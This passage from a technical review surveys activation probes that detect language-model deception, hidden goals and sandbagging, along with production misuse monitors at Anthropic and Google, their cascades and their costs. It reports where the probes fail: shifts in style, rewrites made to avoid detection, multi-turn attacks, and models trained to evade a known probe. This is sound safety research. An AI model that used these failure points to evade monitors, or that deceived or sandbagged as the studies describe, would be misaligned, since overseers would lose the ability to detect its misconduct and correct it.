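| Axial | 61.2% | 29.9% |
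| Covariance | 64.5% | 29.1% |

On Kimi K3, the probes that combine layers and tokens nonlinearly were about four times as good as the linear ensemble, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear ensemble was the best of the four. All the thresholds came from the test data, so a deployed monitor would probably do somewhat worse.

The team also tested lies that nobody could recognize from the transcript alone. In one test, a hint in the prompt made a model change an answer it had given ten times out of ten without the hint. In another, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). On these questions, in every model but the smallest, all four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98. But the researchers kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly truthful or extremely deceptive, which makes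 the classes easier to separate. In the earlier study, a probe flagged 86% of Qwen3-32B's untruthful responses and 43% of its truthful ones.

The hardest test used eight versions of a model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. The axial probe had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals the model didn't have. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and 0.63 on the last. A simpler method asked the model a follow-up question and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe, so using activations from six depths gave no clear advantage in this test.

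Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?* (2026). For each model, that study used validation data to choose the type of classifier and the single layer that the probes read. The probes worked much less well on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results reading several layers, but they also used different training data and a more powerful probe, so the additional layers may not explain the improvement.

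### The gain from combining depths

In *Telling FIBS*, probes that read six layers outperformed single-layer probes on held-out transcripts from Qwen3.5-397B. The single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925 and the single-layer MLP probes 0.956, compared with 0.998 for the six-layer axial probe and 0.997 for the six-layer covariance probe. But the six-layer probes also read many tokens, while the single-layer probes read one. Either difference could account for most of the improvement, and the paper doesn't isolate the effect of the extra layers.

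There is a reason to expect a modest gain from layers alone. Because the stream carries earlier results forward, probes at different depths tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging $m$ equally good probes whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ increases the separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations, by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}.$$

With six layers, a correlation of 0.8 between their errors and normally distributed scores, the factor is 1.10, and an AUROC of 0.925 rises to 0.943. If the errors were independent, the AUROC would rise to 0.9998.

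Studies of factual errors, which do compare one layer with several, found gains of roughly this size. *HalluTracer* averages the scores of probes at every layer. In all 18 combinations tested, this beat the single layer that did best on the training data, and it raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.897. In *PARALLAX*, a detector that read four layers of Llama-3.3-70B beat the best single layer by 0.011 on one dataset and 0.017 on another.

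A probe's performance also depends on how the layers are combined. In *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal*, a single probe reading all 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B had an AUROC of 0.713 on new role-playing data, compared with 0.730 for a probe on seven evenly spaced layers and 0.779 for one on only the five best layers. This is one small model, but the result agrees with the earlier prompt-injection test, in which joining three neighboring layers made a probe slightly worse. Averaging separate probes, as *HalluTracer* does, avoids fitting one set of weights to tens of thousands of inputs.

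Reading several depths also blurs the distinction between reading sites. If a probe sees the stream on entry to layers 24 and 34, it can subtract one from the other:

$$x_{34} - x_{24} = \sum_{l=24}^{33} (a_l + m_l).$$

The difference between the residual stream at two depths ten layers apart is the sum of all the attention and MLP outputs from those ten layers. A linear probe that reads both depths can therefore use this sum, though it cannot separate the individual blocks' contributions or recover the MLPs' hidden activations. If probes on several depths outperform probes on one, part of the gain might come from reading block outputs.

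### The training prompt matters more than the layer

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (earlier titled *Building Better Deception Probes*), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) directly compared the choice of layer with three other choices. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B using the method of contrasting instructions, varying the layer, the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, and the tokens the probe read.

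They then used analysis of variance to divide the differences in AUROC among the four. For the layer, this means averaging the results of all the probes at each layer, measuring how much these averages differ, and expressing that as a share of the total variance. Repeating the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B gave similar results:

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
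| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Variance is in squared units, which exaggerates the contrast. In standard deviations, changing the instructions typically had about five times the effect of changing the layer in Gemma and three and a half times in Llama.

These shares also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. In Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, from about the middle to three-quarters of the way through, while the instructions ranged from white lies to forgery. Had they included the early layers, where Boxo and colleagues' probes performed close to chance, the layer's share would probably have been much larger. The result therefore means only that the choice among reasonable layers matters little.

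Other results from the same study suggest that the training data was the main limitation. At layer 20, a probe trained with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. The single best pair of instructions, chosen on separate validation data, raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. But probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest of it, also at layer 20, scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Such probes may rely on quirks of their datasets, so these scores don't prove that they detect deception. The scores do show that the layer contained enough information to separate the examples, and that the probes trained on instructions did not capture it.

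The amount of training data also matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the six depths fixed and increased their training set from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. Detection of sabotage was still improving at the largest size.

Comparing layers is still worthwhile and takes little effort, since one run of the model can record the residual stream at every depth. The comparison should include several kinds of deception and report each separately, because an average across tests would have hidden the one case where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe depended heavily on its layer.

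## Deception probes under new styles, subjects and datasets

A deception probe can be almost perfect on text like its training data and useless on text that differs only in tone. Several studies from 2026 measured how much accuracy probes lose when the style, the subject or the whole dataset changes. Most of the evidence suggests that the training data causes this loss, rather than a badly chosen layer, which a builder could fix by moving the probe. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from the residual stream.

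### A change of style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The main dataset pairs each factual question with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model to answer honestly or falsely. At each model's best layer, a logistic regression on the activations at the reply's last token separated honest from false answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

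Kumar then tested the probes on eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The average AUROC in the largest model fell to chance. Adding four of the styles to the training data brought it back to about 0.98 on the other four. Papernotes' 2026 summary of the study gives these averages:

| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
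| Neutral text | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral text and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Neutral text and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The residual stream therefore contained a signal that still works when the style changes. Training a probe only on neutral text did not favor this signal over others that worked equally well on that text.

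The scores on neutral text are also suspicious because Kumar's probes were probably detecting the instruction to lie, which is there whether or not the model obeys it. Between 29% and 41% of the replies labeled deceptive may have been correct answers, because the models sometimes failed to lie when told to. A perfect detector of false answers would score those replies like honest ones, which would limit its AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.86. Kumar's probes scored far higher than that.

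Kumar also checked whether the probes were only measuring the model's uncertainty about its next word. The correlation between probe scores and uncertainty was at most 0.454, and removing the part of the scores that uncertainty could explain lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004.

### Was the probe reading the wrong layer?

Kumar had two more datasets, one of role-playing scenarios and one of answers that contradict what the model otherwise appears to believe. Probes transferred poorly between datasets. The best layer may differ between kinds of deception, so Kumar compared three arrangements in the two larger models. Probes are trained on the "source" dataset and tested on the "target" dataset.

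| Arrangement | Layer where the probe learns from source data | Layer where it reads target data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best for the source | Best for the source |
| 2 | Best for the source | Best for the target |
| 3 | Best for the target | Best for the target |

The second arrangement moves the finished probe to another layer, and the third retrains it there. According to Papernotes, the third did worse than the first, by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the 27-billion-parameter one, when it should have done clearly better if the layer were the problem. Gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. Kumar attributes them to geometry, in that the direction separating honest from deceptive examples differs between the two datasets even at the target's best layer.

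This is the most direct evidence so far that moving a probe to another layer won't make it generalize. But it rules out only one alternative layer per target. A third layer might transfer better than either, and the test didn't include attention outputs or MLP layers. The choice of "best layer" is also unreliable when scores are near the maximum. On the neutral factual questions, the best layer was 8 of 26 in the smallest model and 33 of 34 in the next smallest, with almost identical AUROCs.

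Kumar also concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction, partly because the axis along which activations varied most gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five axes gave more than 0.90. This is weak evidence, because a linear probe on five axes still uses one direction in the stream, and the axis of greatest variation may not be the one that separates lies from honest answers. The failed transfers are better evidence that different kinds of deception have different directions.

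### New subjects and new datasets

Deception probes can still work when only the subject of the lies changes. *Rift* (2026) describes probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B that were trained on lies about one kind of fact, such as geography, and tested on lies about another, such as science. At 70% of the model's depth, all six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000, and the transfer from geography to science had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. But all the lies followed the same template, so a probe that detected the template would have scored just as well.

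Results are much worse when the format changes too. The LessWrong post *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different* follows up a 2026 experiment by the same author on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Its probes read the residual stream at 27.5% of depth, to match the layer Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, layer 22 of 80.

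On held-out examples from the same dataset, the probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91. Training on each dataset and testing on the other two gave six transfers per model, or 30 in all, which averaged 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging scored lowest, from 0.157 to 0.273. Excluding those five results raises the average only to 0.52.

A score this far below chance means that the ranking is informative but backwards, as it was for one of the decoders in the human hippocampus. At 0.157, the honest reply gets the higher score in 84% of pairs. Reversing the sign would give 0.843, but an operator would need labeled examples to know to do so. The probe's direction doesn't have to be exactly opposite to produce such a reversal. If a probe trained on sandbagging itself reaches 0.99 and noise is equal in all directions, the role-playing probe needs a cosine of only about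 −0.43 with that probe to score 0.157.

The author lists several limits. The experiment did not include the original 70-billion-parameter model, which wrote all the replies, so the small models were only reading another model's deception. The replies also differ in format, since the role-playing ones are free dialogue and the sandbagging ones are structured multiple-choice answers. The check on the method narrowly failed, because its AUROC was 0.9365 and the minimum set in advance was 0.94.

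The follow-up found that the reversal depends on which tokens the probe reads. In Llama-3.2-3B, with the same layer and replies, the transfer from role-playing to sandbagging scored 0.221 when the author averaged activations over the whole reply and 0.577 when the author averaged them over only the last four tokens. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the choice of tokens had accounted for less than 1% of the variance.

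The sandbagging data also has a shortcut, because most of its deceptive replies answer questions about hazardous knowledge and most of its honest ones answer general-knowledge questions. Classifying replies by question set alone gives an AUROC of 0.946. Nobody has shown that the probes used this shortcut, but it could help explain why even the 1-billion-parameter model scored at least 0.99 within this dataset.

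### A better direction in the same layer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, repeated the test of transfer from role-playing to sandbagging on Llama-3.1-8B. They read layer 15 of 32, where earlier work had found the best transfer, and got an AUROC of 0.606. An earlier experiment on the same model got 0.157 at 27.5% of depth. The two experiments also scaled the activations differently, so depth may not explain the whole difference, but the gap is large enough to justify testing transfer at more than one layer.

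Yoo and Skapars then looked for a better direction within layer 15. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of activations varies most. They took the first 100 axes of the role-playing data and picked a few one at a time, each time adding the axis that most improved the score on the target dataset. The probe's weights still came from the role-playing data alone. With about 14 axes, the AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832, close to the 0.869 of a probe trained on sandbagging itself. On a set of reports about insider trading, about 15 axes raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929.

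This method needs labeled target examples to choose the axes, so it shows what is possible but doesn't give builders a usable procedure. It does change how to read Kumar's result, because two datasets can have different best directions and still share a smaller set of axes that works for both.

Yoo and Skapars also could not find the useful axes by picking those with the most variation or those the original probe weighted most heavily. They did somewhat better by having a language model read the examples at the two ends of each axis, describe the contrast, and judge whether it would generalize. Keeping the 19 axes the model rated highest raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars leave other reading sites as an open question.

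### What probes learn in place of deception

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to identify the accidental signals. They had Llama-3.3-70B and two Gemma models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted the characters' false answers as lies, which some would dispute, because a user can be misled by such an answer whatever the model's reason for giving it.

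Most earlier probes on Llama scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. The researchers then put both answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label. The score of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe trained on contrasting instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of their role-playing probe fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

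Another test put honesty and obedience in conflict. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The options were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on such items, with AUROCs of 0.393 or less. The exception scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on another, in which the character privately held a false belief. Many of the earlier probes had apparently learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying.

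Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the characters when both answers followed the same prompt, and at least 0.900 in all three models. This worked because the researchers knew which signals to separate from truth. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for accidental signals but scored only 0.171 on the characters, so there are other such signals still to be found.

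The same study shows how a narrow dataset can lead to a poor choice of layer. The team's rule was to use the earliest layer with the highest score on held-out training data. For two of the earlier probes, this rule would have picked layers 4 and 5 of 80. The researchers instead used a separate role-playing dataset to choose layers 22 and 36. This is a reason to choose the layer using data from a different source than the training set.

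Researchers disagree about how to address these failures. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception worry them and use a matched probe for each, while Hollinsworth and colleagues argue for more flexible probes and much more diverse training data. Matched probes are reasonable when the threat is known. When it isn't, the recovery on unseen styles favors broader training data, but a larger classifier is not enough by itself. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report that on lies unlike those in training, language models fine-tuned to detect lies barely beat models that were only prompted to detect them.

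### Recognizing deception and producing it

Part of the problem may be that a probe detects text about deception rather than deception itself. Apollo Research, which published Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work, cautions that their main probe may do this, because its scores were far lower on chat unrelated to deception. Such a probe might raise a false alarm when a model reads a story about fraud and miss a model that is committing fraud.

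In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction for recognizing deception is also active when a model deceives. They showed Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B their own earlier replies, one at a time, and asked whether each was deceptive. Another language model had already labeled the replies. A probe read the residual stream at three-quarters of the depth in both models, just before the model gave its verdict. Its cross-validated AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 when the model saw the answer without the reasoning behind it. The probe did at least as well as the models' own verdicts, which scored 0.877 and 0.922.

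The researchers then applied the same direction to the models' activations from when they wrote the replies. In pairs of replies to the same scenario, one deceptive and one not, the deceptive reply scored higher 66% to 69% of the time. This is not good evidence of even a weak signal, because between about a quarter and a half of 100 random directions at the same layer, depending on the model and the type of probe, separated the pairs at least as well.

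Random directions did so well because the averaged activations vary mostly along a few axes, and the main one tracks the length of the reply. In GPT-OSS, the probe separated pairs of replies that had the same label but came from different prompts about as well as it separated pairs with different labels, so the prompt alone could explain the result.

Asad and colleagues do not claim that the models were unaware of their deception. The probe was trained on a single token before a verdict but tested on an average over a whole reply, so the signal may have been present at a few tokens and lost in the average. On Qwen's final answer alone, the best probe was right in 78% of pairs, but about 8% of random directions did as well. A builder who wants to catch a model's own lies should still train and test probes on activations recorded while that model is lying.

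### What a probe reads and what the model uses

Even a probe trained on a model's own activity may rely on signals that have little effect on what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this using Gemma-2-9B, which had to judge factual statements as true or false after an instruction to deceive. Their probe was Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction at layer 20 of 42, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

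The researchers broke the direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features (16,384 in this case), few of them active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Chance would give fewer than one, so the lists are related, but most of the features that lined up best with the probe were not the ones to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

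The next step was to remove 16 features at a time from the stream and let the model finish its answer. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest effect on the answer by the second ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
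| Chosen by alignment and by how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features that lined up best with the probe changed its score three times as much as removing the shared features, but changed half as many answers. When the researchers also considered how active each feature was, removing the 16 they chose changed more answers than removing the shared features. The probe therefore does contain information about what drives the answer, though its weights alone are a poor guide to it.

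Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction has some influence on the model. Removing the features did not make the model honest. In one run on 800 statements, 86 answers switched from "True" to "False", four switched the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

These results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. The method also depends on the autoencoder preserving the signal the probe uses. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a probe for code written to cheat on tests, the reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal, and removing features barely affected the original probe.

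Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that a model trained against a known probe can learn to avoid it. A probe on the shared features alone might work better after such training and on new kinds of deception, but Tiwari and colleagues did not build one.

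## Misuse monitors at Anthropic and Google that read all layers or one

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a design for probes that screen traffic to their commercial models for dangerous requests. Anthropic's probe reads every layer and processes tokens with a simple method, while Google's reads one layer in the middle of the model and uses a more complex method to combine tokens. Both companies report good results, but the designs differ in too many ways for the results to show how many layers a monitor should read.

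### A linear probe on every layer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's defense against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes, the probe scores the exchange at every token. Let $x_t^{(l)}$ be the activation vector of token $t$ at layer $l$. The probe joins the vectors from all $L$ layers end to end and applies one set of weights:

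$$\psi_t = [x_t^{(1)};\, x_t^{(2)};\, \dots;\, x_t^{(L)}], \qquad z_t = W\cdot\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability. The paper calls its inputs "intermediate activations". Its cost formula counts one stream-width vector per layer, so they are presumably the residual stream.

Training all the weights together lets the probe do more than average the outputs of separate probes. Like the deception probes that read several depths, it can subtract one layer's residual stream from a later layer's to use what the blocks in between added.

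During training, the researchers averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

If one harmless token scores 10 and the other 15 in the window score −2, the average is −1.25, so the spike doesn't make the text look harmful. Of the window lengths tested, about 16 tokens worked best. In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

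Each label applies to a whole exchange, which caused another difficulty. Two exchanges with opposite labels can begin with the same harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 50% throughout that paragraph. The researchers weighted each token's training loss in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the token's smoothed score. A token with a smoothed score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can score the opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss.

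Anthropic tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to get past the safeguards. The alarm threshold was set so that the probe would block 0.1% of the ordinary chatbot conversations in WildChat. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Reading fewer layers consistently gave worse results.

This is good evidence that a linear probe on a single layer misses useful information, but it doesn't show whether the gain comes from reading different depths or from having more weights to fit. Removing the smoothing or the weighted loss also made the probe worse. The attacks were a fixed collection, so nobody was adapting to the layers the probe read.

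In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues found that linear probes still performed well right up to the last layer, which suggested that the choice of a single layer mattered little. This is compatible with a benefit from combining layers, because layers that perform equally well separately can still make partly different mistakes.

### A middle layer and three ways to combine tokens

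*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the prompt. The probes read the residual stream halfway through the model. A small network with two layers of 100 units turns each token's residual stream vector into a shorter vector $y_j$. The researchers tried several ways to turn these vectors into a single score for the prompt.

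In an attention probe, each head has two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$. The product $v\cdot y_j$ is the token's value, and $q\cdot y_j$ determines how much that value counts. The head's output is a weighted average over all $n$ tokens:

$$A = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q\cdot y_j}}.$$

A MultiMax probe takes the highest value instead, $\max_j (v\cdot y_j)$. The third design, which the researchers selected for further experiments, computes the weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

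$$R = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}.$$

All three use several heads, typically ten, and combine their outputs.

The difference matters when a prompt is long. Suppose one dangerous token has a value of 10 and $q\cdot y_j = 5$, and every other token has a value of −1 and $q\cdot y_j = 0$. The dangerous token then gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of any other. If the alarm threshold is zero, an attention probe detects the token in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, because the weighted average is 0.42. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.98 and the probe misses it. MultiMax gives 10 and the rolling average gives about 9.4 at both lengths.

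Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, since a longer prompt is more likely to trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million has a misleadingly high value, and these errors are independent, a 1,000-token prompt triggers an alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The rolling average can suppress many of these errors. For example, if one token has a value of 10 but no extra attention weight, and its neighbors have a value of −1, the window's average is only 0.1.

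### From short prompts to long ones

The researchers trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples that included no long prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts made up mostly of ordinary code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The last column below combines the errors on nine test sets, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

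| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention in rolling windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
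| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Every probe in the table reads the same layer, but they miss anywhere from 0.4% to 99.1% of long attacks. The attention probe trained on long prompts did well, so the layer contained the necessary information and the probe could use it. Including long prompts made training take 22 times as much compute, while the rolling-window probes did nearly as well with short training examples.

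The moving-average row uses the method Cunningham and colleagues introduced in 2025, not Anthropic's newer system. The newer system reads more layers and, unlike the 2025 method, applies smoothing and the weighted loss during training.

No probe was best on every test. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection.

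In an appendix, the researchers repeated the comparison on a different model, Gemma-2-9B, using public datasets on a different subject, in which the training and test examples were alike. The attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression, and the rolling windows offered no advantage. This is evidence that the attention probe had trouble with long prompts because of the distribution shift. The researchers did not vary the layer, so the appendix doesn't help in choosing a depth.

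### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Both companies pair the probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe screens every exchange, and the language model, which takes more compute, runs on only some of them. In Anthropic's version, any exchange that the probe scores above a threshold goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The researchers kept the probe's score because the probe and the classifier make less correlated mistakes than two text classifiers do.

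This system ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, beginning in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the final score cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated. The 0.05% is therefore not the probe's own false-positive rate.

A probe used as the first stage of a cascade that escalates 5.5% of traffic needs to do well at a false-positive rate of about 5%, which could change the choice of reading site. Probe B in the example at the start was useless at 1% because 50 harmless requests scored higher than every harmful one, but in this role it would catch every harmful request. Builders should compare sites at the rate at which the probe will raise alarms.

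Cunningham and colleagues express the cost of a cascade as

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the probe, $C_2$ the cost of the classifier, and $f$ the fraction of harmless traffic that reaches the classifier. If the probe costs almost nothing and $f$ is 0.055, the cascade costs about 5.5% as much as running the classifier on everything. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional computation at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

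In about 198,000 attempts to break the production system, testers found one serious vulnerability. They had found two in 226,000 attempts against a separate classifier that read every exchange. These numbers are too small to conclude that the cascade is safer, but there is no sign that it protects much less well, even though it uses less compute.

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. According to the main text, the best setting defers 8% of cases to Flash, though an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. At that setting, the cascade had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, but the margins of uncertainty overlap.

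In both systems, an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the second classifier, which is a language model. Cunningham and colleagues warned that this could help an attacker if the probe is easier to fool than the second classifier. Improving the second classifier can't fix such mistakes, but choosing better layers for the probe to read might.

### What each reading site costs

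A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads, so a probe on all $L$ layers of a stream of width $d$ takes $2Ld$ operations per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, with each activation stored in two bytes, the costs per token are:

| What the probe reads | Values | Memory | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer | 4,096 | 8 kB | 8,192 |
| One MLP hidden layer | 14,336 | 29 kB | 28,672 |
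| Residual stream at all 32 layers | 131,072 | 262 kB | 262,144 |
| All 32 MLP hidden layers | 458,752 | 918 kB | 917,504 |

The model itself uses about 16 billion operations per token, so even the last row adds less than 0.006%. The type of classifier can affect the added computation more than where it reads. On one layer of Llama's residual stream, a small network like Google's would use about 840,000 operations, more than three times as many as a linear probe on all the layers.

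Memory is mostly a problem during training. A monitor on live traffic can compute one layer's contribution to the score, add it to a running total and discard the activations. Attention probes don't need to keep old tokens either. Google's researchers show that each head can update its average with

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}(v\cdot y_{n+1} - A_n),$$

where $\beta_{n+1}$ is the new token's share of the total weight so far. The head has to store only the average and the total weight.

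Training a monitor usually means going through the same examples many times, so the builder must save the activations or recompute them on each pass. For a million tokens, about the length of one of Google's longest prompts, the saved activations would take up 8 GB for one layer of Llama's residual stream, 262 GB for the residual stream at all layers, and 918 GB for all the MLP hidden layers.

Google and Anthropic give opposite advice on storing activations. Google recommends saving them to disk, which makes it faster to try new probes on a single layer. Anthropic recommends rerunning the model during training, because moving activations from every layer in and out of storage took much longer than recomputing them. Training on all the hidden layers would involve moving 3.5 times as much data as Anthropic's approach would on the same model, so recomputing is probably better there too.

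### Getting activations out of serving software

On live traffic, most of the delay may come from getting the activations to the probe. Khatri estimates the time that a probe adds to each step of text generation as

$$\Delta \approx m\,(t_c + t_p),$$

where $m$ is the number of layer-token pairs it reads, $t_c$ the time to copy one activation vector out, and $t_p$ the time the probe spends on it. For each new token, $m$ is 1 for a probe on one layer and 32 for a probe on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

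Khatri timed GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. Eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the generation time. Generation is much faster on a GPU, so the same delay would be a larger share of the time.

Popular serving programs make this harder because they don't normally give other software access to a model's internal states. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that adds this access to vLLM and lets users select which states to save or change in a configuration file. Khatri's vLLM support works only with CUDA graphs turned off, because these prerecorded sequences of GPU operations bypass the code that captures activations. A builder would lose the speedup from CUDA graphs even when reading a single layer.

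Software designed for production can keep the overhead small. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the residual stream at a chosen set of layers in Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced output by only 0.6%, though it ran on its own additional GPU.

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, ran 1,000 small classifiers at once in vLLM, across several layers and tokens, and kept 97% to 98% of the normal output speed. Their software processes each layer's activations as that layer runs. Storing them instead would take GPU memory from the key-value cache, which holds what attention needs from earlier tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, that cache takes 131 kB per token, and storing the residual stream from all layers as well would triple the total.

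Reading an MLP hidden layer takes little computation by these measures, so the need for custom code may discourage builders more than the computation does.

### Layers and tokens changed together

Google's researchers did not compare their probes with all-layer probes, which they list as a limitation. Anthropic's researchers varied the number of layers, but only with a linear probe. The two systems also protect different models against different dangers, and one reads whole exchanges while the other reads prompts. Anthropic's 1.4% attack success rate and Google's 2.64% weighted error therefore can't be compared.

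Reading all layers might help Google's probes less than it helped Anthropic's, because Google's are nonlinear and depend less on processing that the model has already done. Google also trained its probes on only 3,175 examples, far fewer than the number of inputs an all-layer probe would have. Testing this would require training linear and nonlinear probes on one layer and on all layers, using the same examples and the same way of combining tokens.

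Alfano and colleagues describe both Anthropic's linear probe and Google's attention probe as a choice of layers followed by a choice of how to combine tokens, which is a convenient framework for such a test. Their own probe combines tokens with a small recurrent network, which updates a summary of the conversation at each token. With each monitor's threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in validation data, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model, reading the text. They credit the recurrent design and a large training set for the improvement over earlier probes.

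Other studies that compare one layer with several on the same data have also varied something besides the number of layers. *ForeSight* (2026) reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B, a method that combines layers had an average F1 of 73.1, against 59.9 for the best single-layer probe. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught. But the method also selects which features to use, and this selection alone improved results on another model. The "best" single layer also scored slightly lower than the last layer, which had an F1 of 60.9, so the baseline may not have been as strong as its name suggests.

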